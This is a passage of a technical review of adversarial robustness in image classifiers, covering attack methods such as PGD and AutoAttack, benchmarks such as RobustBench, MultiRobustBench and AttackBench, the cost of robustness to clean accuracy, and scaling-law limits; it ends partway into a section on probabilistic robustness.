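# Open problems in adversarial robustness: standard datasets, theories of vulnerability, and explanation tools for detecting attacks

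## What is an adversarial attack, and what does it mean for a model to be robust?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have found the same weakness in speech recognition, malware detection and text models. After more than a decade of work, they have not removed it even from small image classifiers.

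The problem is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found how to compute adversarial inputs efficiently. Szegedy's group also showed that these inputs easily fooled deep image networks, which had just begun to do very well on ordinary tests.

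Ordinary tests measure a model's average performance, so they can miss the worst cases that an attacker looks for. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker can search for the failure deliberately instead of relying on random trials.

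Such a search against a finished model in use is called evasion. In poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, tampering with the training data or the training process so that the finished model is faulty. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants training images that carry a small pattern and a false label, and the trained model then gives that label to any picture with the pattern. Cleaning the training data can help against poisoning, but it does nothing when the data were sound and the problem is the new input. Adversarial robustness usually means robustness to evasion, and the rest of this report uses the term in that sense.

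### The definition and its weak spot

Let f be the classifier, x an input with true label y, and δ a change to the input. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

‖δ‖ ≤ ε  and  f(x + δ) ≠ y,

while the true label of x + δ is still y. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and the double bars stand for some measure of size. If any wrong label will do, the attack is untargeted. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label, it is targeted.

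The clause about the true label is hard to apply to photographs, because no formula can check it. Researchers instead choose ε so small that no change within it could plausibly turn a cat into a dog, and then treat the original label as still correct. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) recomputed the true label after each attack in an artificial task where a simple sum determines it, and used the original label for real images.

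The size of a change to an image is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. For example, each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, about 3% of the range, produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. Shifting a single number from 0 to 1 produces a change of size 1 in both norms. The single shift is therefore about 32 times larger than the spread-out one in the ℓ∞ norm, but smaller in the ℓ2 norm.

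The usual test on CIFAR-10 sets an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature survey that includes a testing tool, credits that convention to Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Such a budget does not match human sight, since moving a photograph one pixel to the left can exceed it many times over, though a viewer would hardly notice. Joysula Rao of IBM made the same complaint about the ℓ2 norm at a workshop in December 2018, according to the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019). Carlini and colleagues concede that these budgets are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend them because a model that fails under a small, precisely stated budget will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic conditions too. That seems right, but a model that withstands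 every change within the 8/255 budget may still be fooled by a rotation or a sticker.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

The budget is one part of a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities for a given application. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, since the attacker only needs a program that still does its harm and passes as benign. Making a benign program look malicious would not help the attacker. Without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, because an attacker with no limits can always replace the whole image. An attack must also fall within the stated threat model to refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to withstand ℓ2 changes up to 1.5, a successful attack with a small ℓ∞ change may be useful to know about, but Carlini and colleagues would not count it as a break.

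Attackers are classed mainly as white-box or black-box, depending on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a confidence score for every label or just the winning label. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may know the design of the network but not its weights.

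Hiding a model's weights gives only limited protection. If the model returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the effect of each change to the input by trying it. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move along the boundary between two labels towards the original image. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples for it, and sends them to the target model, where many of them also work.

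Researchers conventionally test against a white-box attacker who also knows the defence in full. A model that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who can only send queries, but the reverse is not true. Real attackers are often much cruder. One study that NIST describes found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing perturbations. White-box tests therefore measure the worst case and are a poor guide to what a typical fraudster does.

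### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to help explain why adversarial attacks work. Suppose a linear classifier labels images of CIFAR-10 size as "cat" or "dog". It multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

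An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts 8/255 from each value with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to each value with a negative weight. (Ignore the pixels that are already fully black or white.) One such change moves the score by about 0.0003. But all of them push the same way, so together they move it by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

A picture that scored a comfortable +0.5 now scores −0.46, and the cat is a dog.

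If each change keeps its size but has its direction chosen at random, the resulting noise is exactly as large as the attack by either norm, but most of its effects on the score cancel. The typical sum of n random signs grows only with the square root of n. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the score typically moves by 55 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, and the model still classifies the picture as a cat. The attack moves the score about 55 times as far as noise of the same size. This ratio grows with the size of the image, and would be nearly 390 for a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

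Experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, support this. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25 per pixel, which leaves the digits legible, the attack raised the error rate to 99%. They also trained a neural network, which got 89.4% of attacked digits wrong after ordinary training. Training on digits with random changes of the same size as the attack's lowered this only to 86.2%, while training on attacked digits lowered it to 17.9%, at least against the same attack. The linear argument works for linear models, but how much of the vulnerability of deep networks it explains is disputed.

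### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to a particular image plays the role that fixed pixel weights play in a linear model. The loss is a number that is large when the output is wrong, and the gradient gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method, from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This single step is the best possible attack on a linear model. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can fail.

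Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the image back within the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection changes any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest permitted value. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget, runs the procedure several times and keeps the most damaging result. Stevinson and colleagues, for instance, used 50 steps of size ε/4 and five starts.

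PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss there was nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though isolated points with higher loss might exist. Some defences also scramble the gradient, on purpose or by accident, so that PGD fails even though adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knows about the defence can get round this by querying the model or using a different loss. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence.

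Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. The formula is

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change for the current weights, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even that change does little harm. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions with their correct labels. The attacks have to be fresh each time because the weights have changed since the last ones were made. This takes a lot of computation, since ten steps of PGD add ten forward and backward passes through the network to every adjustment. Mądry and colleagues found that it also takes a considerably larger network than ordinary classification does, and the resulting model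 is usually less accurate on unaltered images.

If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough loss would guarantee that the model is robust on those images. PGD may not find the worst change, so a low loss shows only that PGD failed to fool the model. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried, is likewise an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack could lower it.

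### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training aims to make a model get more attacked inputs right, whereas a certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget alters the model's output on a given input. Formal verification can provide this proof by checking the network's calculations mathematically, but it takes a great deal of computation for large networks. Another method is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, has the model label each one, and returns the most frequent label. The proof holds only for the stated norm and budget.

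A detector leaves the classifier as it is and flags inputs that appear to be attacked, so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person. Detection may not be easier than classifying attacked inputs correctly, even though a detector does not have to recover the right label. NIST cites work showing that detection is as difficult as building a robust model, and an earlier study in which two researchers got past ten published detectors. Unlike the other defences, a detector also turns away an honest user with every false alarm.

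### Where the three-part agenda comes from

The call for common datasets, a theory of vulnerability and explanation tools goes back at least to the 2018 workshop at which Rao spoke, a two-day meeting in Berkeley funded by the US intelligence community. Casola and Ali (2019), in *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms and Systems for Detection and Mitigation*, tabulated the speakers' hopes for the field. Terry Boult wanted large, realistic datasets for "open-set" recognition, where a system encounters kinds of object it wasn't trained on. Rama Chellappa wanted more theoretical analysis. Anish Athalye wanted more principled evaluations within three to five years and an answer to the question "What is an adversarial example?" within ten. Yunyao Li hoped for robust, explainable models that could move easily between languages. Each speaker's wishes were their own, and nobody in the table proposed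 using explanations to detect attacks.

*Security of Machine Learning*, the record of a July 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, makes that connection explicit. In it, Biggio, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the field had "no comprehensive theory", and they organised the discussion around four themes: attacks, defences, foundations and explainability. Under foundations, they asked whether adversarial robustness can be formalised and what guarantees a theory could give. Under explainability, they asked how attacks relate to explanations and whether explanations can be trusted at all. A working group on explainability and security could not settle how an explanation should behave under attack. A tiny change to the input suggests that the explanation should barely change, but a large change in the explanation would expose the attack. The list of possible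 topics also included new benchmark datasets.

Recent reviews repeat these requests, though what is missing differs by field. For tabular data, such as rows of financial records, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found no widely accepted evaluation guidelines, many outdated or poorly documented datasets, and little theory. Of the 61 attacks it covered, 21 came without code. Image research has shared tests, but the complaint there is that they are too narrow. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), which covers attacks that alter a single pixel, reports that researchers rely heavily on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and patch models after the fact without addressing the causes of the weakness. Stevinson and colleagues, who propose their own explanation of those causes, note that earlier accounts give no mechanism,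 at the level of a network's internal representations, for why particular changes succeed or why attacks transfer from one model to another.

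## How is robustness measured, and how far has it got?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so a weak attack makes a new defence look more robust than it is. For years, most researchers chose and tuned the attacks on their own defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested 49 published models with one fixed set of attacks and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those.

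### How weak tests made models look robust

The usual test was PGD with a fixed step size. Large steps overshoot the most damaging image, and small ones may not reach it. When Croce and Hein tried seven step sizes on well-known MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, the loss mostly stopped rising after a few iterations. Even an attack with 1,000 iterations of PGD could therefore be weak.

The choice of loss caused worse failures. A classifier gives each label i a score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct label, and its gradient is

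∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ.

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, and the gradient is close to zero. Suppose a two-label model scores "cat" 1.1 above "dog", which makes the probability of "cat" 75%. Multiplying all the model's scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But "cat" now leads by 110, and the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁴⁸, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computer rounds it to zero, so the gradient becomes zero and PGD has no direction to move in.

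Gradient masking made some published models look robust to one attack when another could break them. For one CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, an attack on the cross-entropy loss left 89.48% of test images correctly classified, while an attack on a different loss left none. The original paper had reported 31.4%. Rounding each pixel to a few levels also causes gradient masking, because the model's output then changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

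### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack is a set of four attacks. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail on it.

Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the last check, unless it already halved the step size at that check. After each halving, it restarts from the most damaging image found so far.

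One version maximises cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct label scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.4, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant of this loss, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, that is all of them.

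The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the model label it differently, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so a defence that only masks gradients gives no protection against it.

Croce and Hein fixed all of AutoAttack's settings in advance and kept them the same for every dataset, model and norm, so users can't weaken the test by picking a bad step size, and figures from different papers become comparable.

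Using four attacks matters because each can fail badly alone. On its worst model, the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD left robust accuracy 89 points higher than the best of the four did. The largest gaps for the others were 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for the DLR version of Auto-PGD. Square Attack was usually weaker than the others on CIFAR-10, yet it was the strongest on nearly all the MNIST models. AutoAttack failed to lower the published robust accuracy of only one model, where its result was 0.03 points higher. That model's developers had tested it with 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

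### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Its main tracks use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 labels) and 4/255 on ImageNet. Another track uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Separate tracks cover common corruptions (ordinary image damage with no attacker involved). Submitters must give the organisers their model's weights and point to a public paper, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves.

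They exclude three kinds of defence, because standard attacks can fail on them without the model being robust:

- models whose gradient with respect to the input is generally zero, such as those that round their inputs;
- models with random components, whose answer to the same image can vary;
- models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, which makes gradients very costly to compute.

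These exclusions keep even good defences of these kinds off the leaderboard, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge the resulting bias. They argue that a reliable figure for fewer defences is more useful than an inflated one for all of them. Randomness has its uses, including in certified defences, but Croce and Hein had run AutoAttack on randomised models in nine tests, and every result was lower than the published one, seven of them by more than 10 points.

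A defence can also do well on a fixed test because it happens to resist those particular attacks, so RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest figure anyone has obtained as the "best known" robust accuracy. For example, Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% for their model, and AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%. FAB had found no adversarial examples for it, and Square Attack did much better than the attacks with full access to the gradients, which is suspicious because an attacker who knows more should not do worse. The organisers restarted Square Attack 30 times and got the figure down to 7.40%. They then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieve.

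For a few models, a certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, alongside the upper bound from attacks. RobustBench lists a small certified network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 points. However, the network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The models at the top of the leaderboard have no comparable lower bound.

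### Testing the attacks

An attack's published code can also be at fault. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. Each implementation was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and run against five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

Their score covers all budgets at once. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against the budget ε and measure the area A under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They also construct a best possible attacker, by taking for each image the smallest successful change that any of the implementations found. If ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ the budget at which this ideal attacker fools the model on every image, and A* the area under its curve, then

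optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*).

For example, if clean accuracy is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, then ρε₀ is 0.09. If A* is 0.03 and an attack's area is 0.045, its optimality is (0.09 − 0.045)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 75%. Optimality ranges from 0% for an attack that never succeeds to 100% for one that always matches the ideal attacker.

Auto-PGD led the ℓ∞ ranking on CIFAR-10 with 97.6%, compared with 62.9% for the lowest-scoring versions of the single-step fast gradient sign method. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which supports combining several attacks.

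The same attack could score very differently depending on whose code ran it, so a researcher who picked the wrong library could unknowingly overestimate a model's robustness. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the version in the ART library about 26%. ART's version made five random starts where the original made one, and so used up its allowed passes before it had tried smaller perturbation budgets. The low score is partly a result of Cinà and colleagues' limit on passes, without which the extra restarts would do no harm. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version 97%. The original maximised cross-entropy by default, and the other used the DLR loss. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, some of which made attacks crash.

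The ideal attacker is limited by the 102 implementations it is built from. If a defence masks its gradients from all of them, a high optimality score does not indicate how many adversarial examples they missed.

### The best results so far

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the top model on RobustBench in April 2026 had a best-known robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It misclassifies about 630 of the 10,000 test images without an attack and roughly 2,000 more under attack. The result was published at ICML 2024 in a study of scaling laws for robustness. The leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026, but this does not prove that progress has stopped, since a model appears there only if somebody submits it.

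The table shows some of the steps that led there. A WideResNet is a common image network with wider layers. The first number in its name is the layer count, and the second is how many times wider the layers are than in the basic design.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
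| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 model is Mądry and colleagues' own, and the later ones still use forms of adversarial training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names a different leader, the same WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse added, at 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. MeanSparse modifies a model after training to suppress small variations in its internal features. The robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, and an adaptive attack has since lowered it. The adaptive attack runs the modified model unchanged but calculates gradients through a smooth approximation of the added operation. RobustBench lists a similar correction for CIFAR-100.

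| Base model | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, AutoAttack showed a gain of one to two points, but the adaptive attack showed a loss. AutoAttack had not issued a warning for any of the three. A lead of a point or two on AutoAttack alone is therefore weak evidence that a new kind of defence works, even on a leaderboard that excludes the most troublesome kinds.

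Bunzel also lists MeanSparse models as the most robust on ImageNet, at 62.12%, and on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, at 87.28%. Both figures come from AutoAttack and may be too high for the same reason.

### Does more training data help?

Much of the progress since 2018 came with more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers now add synthetic ones from image generators. On RobustBench, the best-known robust accuracy for WideResNet-70-16 was 57.14% without extra images, 64.20% with a million synthetic ones, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. The last increase suggests that image quality matters as well as quantity, but the comparison is rough because the models came from different papers with different training methods.

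*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a 2024 paper, allows a closer comparison. Its WideResNet-34-10 reached 57.09% with no added images, while its slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10 reached 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images. Returns appear to shrink after that. The 2024 record is three points higher than the 2023 model in the table, but it used six times as many synthetic images and a larger network.

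Small networks trained only on the standard images remain far behind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies forms of adversarial training that use little compute, in which a model can suddenly lose its robustness to strong attacks partway through training. Its safeguard prevented this in all four CIFAR-10 runs, and it reports 50.45% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18, a small standard network. This was 0.46 points above the strongest published fast method. A method that uses more compute had already reached 52.48% with a ResNet-18 in 2022, also without extra images.

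### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's score for comparison. Bunzel's VanillaBench makes this comparison for 186 RobustBench models on four tracks, subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary, or "vanilla", model from that of each robust model. The vanilla baselines include the best and median models on public leaderboards, the best model up to the year the robust model appeared, and a model with the same architecture. The table gives the mean loss in clean accuracy on each track, in percentage points.

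| Track | Robust models | Loss against best ordinary model | Loss against same or similar architecture | Loss against exactly the same architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

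(A caption in the paper says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy. The paper's own tables, which give a mean of 87.49%, contradict it.)

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model mixes the accuracy lost to robustness with the effect of different architectures, so comparisons between matched architectures are more informative. But in 94 of the 184 matches, Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The proxy for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has an accuracy of 95.34%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0%, so this baseline is probably too low and understates the accuracy lost.

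On CIFAR-100 the error is in the opposite direction. Bunzel reports that the top model, with 75.13% clean accuracy, is 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies that the proxy scores 95.34%. But that is the CIFAR-10 figure, and an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Bunzel seems to have used the wrong dataset's baseline, which would inflate the 17.5-point mean. The 14.0-point estimate from exact matches is better, though it is based on only ten models.

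These averages also include many older models, and the best recent ones lose less clean accuracy. The WideResNet-28-10 with 67.73% robust accuracy has a clean accuracy of 92.16%. RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture at 94.78% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The loss is 2.6 points against that baseline and 3.8 against Bunzel's. It might be larger if the ordinary network had also been trained on 20 million synthetic images.

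Robust models have other weaknesses besides lower clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that most are badly underconfident, meaning that they are right more often than their predicted probabilities imply. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary model. Rescaling the scores after training removed much of the difference. Models trained for ℓ∞ robustness were also worse at detecting images unlike anything in their training data, but they tended to do better on images with ordinary damage such as noise.

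Combining models can recover much of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, reaches 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The most robust model on that track scores 75.22% and 42.66%, so the mixture is almost eight points higher in clean accuracy and less than one point lower in robust accuracy. At least part of the measured loss therefore comes from current training methods, even though theorists have proved that some loss is unavoidable in certain simplified settings.

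## What do the standard datasets leave out or get wrong?

The usual CIFAR-10 robustness test assumes that an image's original label is still correct after any attack within the 8/255 budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that this assumption is false for many of the images that fool a highly robust network.

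### Would more computing power be enough?

The 73.71% model at the top of RobustBench came out of this work. To plan it, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. For synthetic images of ideal quality, one of these laws is

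L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but the 0.48 stays. The loss combines performance on clean and attacked images, and a fitted straight line converts it into accuracy under a PGD attack:

robust accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L.

A network with 316 million parameters trained on 100 million ideal images has a predicted loss of 0.68, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. With unlimited parameters and images, the predicted loss falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at about 90%.

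Progress towards that plateau is slow. Training the record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. With 10²⁵ operations, the law predicts a loss of 0.53, or about 86% accuracy. Matching human performance would require roughly 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take 25,000 high-end GPUs 3,000 years.

The estimate extends a curve about nine powers of ten beyond the largest training run. A second law with a different formula has a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the plateau to about 87%. Both laws describe one training method and one family of networks, so a better method could have a different limit.

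The scaling laws worked well when extrapolated less far. They implied that the previous record model was too large for its amount of training data. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third the size reached 71.59%, beating the old record of 70.69%. The 73.71% model used a larger budget and 500 million training samples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic images.

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

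The plateau could be a flaw in the scaling laws, or some attacked images could be impossible to classify correctly. To find out, the team examined the 2,629 test images that the record model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled all the attacked images, marked their confidence in each answer as low or high, and then labelled the unattacked versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the attacked versions as a fourth participant.

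On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If people classified the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label, because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else. The others showed no clear object.

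This is weak evidence for a human ceiling at 90%. Only three people took part, all from the researchers' own group, and nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model got right. Even without an attack, the model misclassifies about 630 test images, so some of the 727 may have been hard to recognise from the start. The attacks were designed to fool a network, and an attack designed to fool people might lower human accuracy further, so the 90.46% is not a human robust accuracy in the sense that 73.71% is the model's.

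The evidence that invalid images exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact number, but their existence alone makes 100% the wrong target. If an attack has turned a horse into a convincing dog, the benchmark counts the answer "dog" as wrong. Removing such images, as Bartoldson and colleagues propose, raises the record model's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The gap between them barely changes, from 16.8 to 17.0 points, so the model still scores well below people on images that people can recognise.

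An attack produces a different picture for each model it targets, so removing the same 727 images for every model would not work well, and someone would have to check the images again for each new record. Earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so invalid images probably matter most near the top of a leaderboard. They may also harm training. In one example, the ten-step attack used in adversarial training turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label remained "horse".

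### One norm and one budget

Even with perfect labels, a leaderboard track like those of Croce and colleagues tests robustness under only one norm and one budget. Changing one pixel from black to white, as in the attacks covered by *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, has an ℓ∞ size of 1 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. These far exceed the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, so neither track includes such a change.

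*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks per model. Three of the types limit the change to the image by its ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, and a fourth limits it by a learned measure of how different two images look. The other five shift colours, move pixels slightly, stretch the image elastically, or alter its JPEG compression (two types).

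A model's raw accuracy would depend heavily on how strong each attack was. Dai and colleagues therefore divide it by the accuracy of a specialist, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on exactly that attack:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy) / (specialist's accuracy).

If the specialist gets 50% of attacked images right and the model gets 30%, the ratio is 60.

The best average ratio across all 180 attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was only 3.30. Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, even the model with that ratio got at most 3.3% of images right under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten labels. A model can do worse than guessing because the attacker steers it towards wrong answers. The hardest attacks to resist were elastic stretching and small pixel movements, where the best average ratios were 38.48 and 50.35.

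Methods that help against one norm did not reliably help here. Among models trained on the learned measure of visual difference, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio. Adding a million synthetic images raised the average ratio and left the worst-case ratio about the same. The huge synthetic datasets behind recent RobustBench records may therefore have done little against the most damaging attacks outside the benchmark.

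All 16 models date from 2023 or earlier. More recently, *Auto-ART* reported a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models. That result comes from one independent researcher using a different measure, so it cannot show whether the problem has shrunk.

### Random changes instead of the worst one

Sometimes the concern is ordinary disturbance, such as noise from a camera, and no attacker is involved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measure how often a model stays correct under random changes:

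PR(x, ε) = probability that f(x + δ) = y,

where δ is a random change from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise, with a size of at most ε. PR stands for probabilistic robustness.

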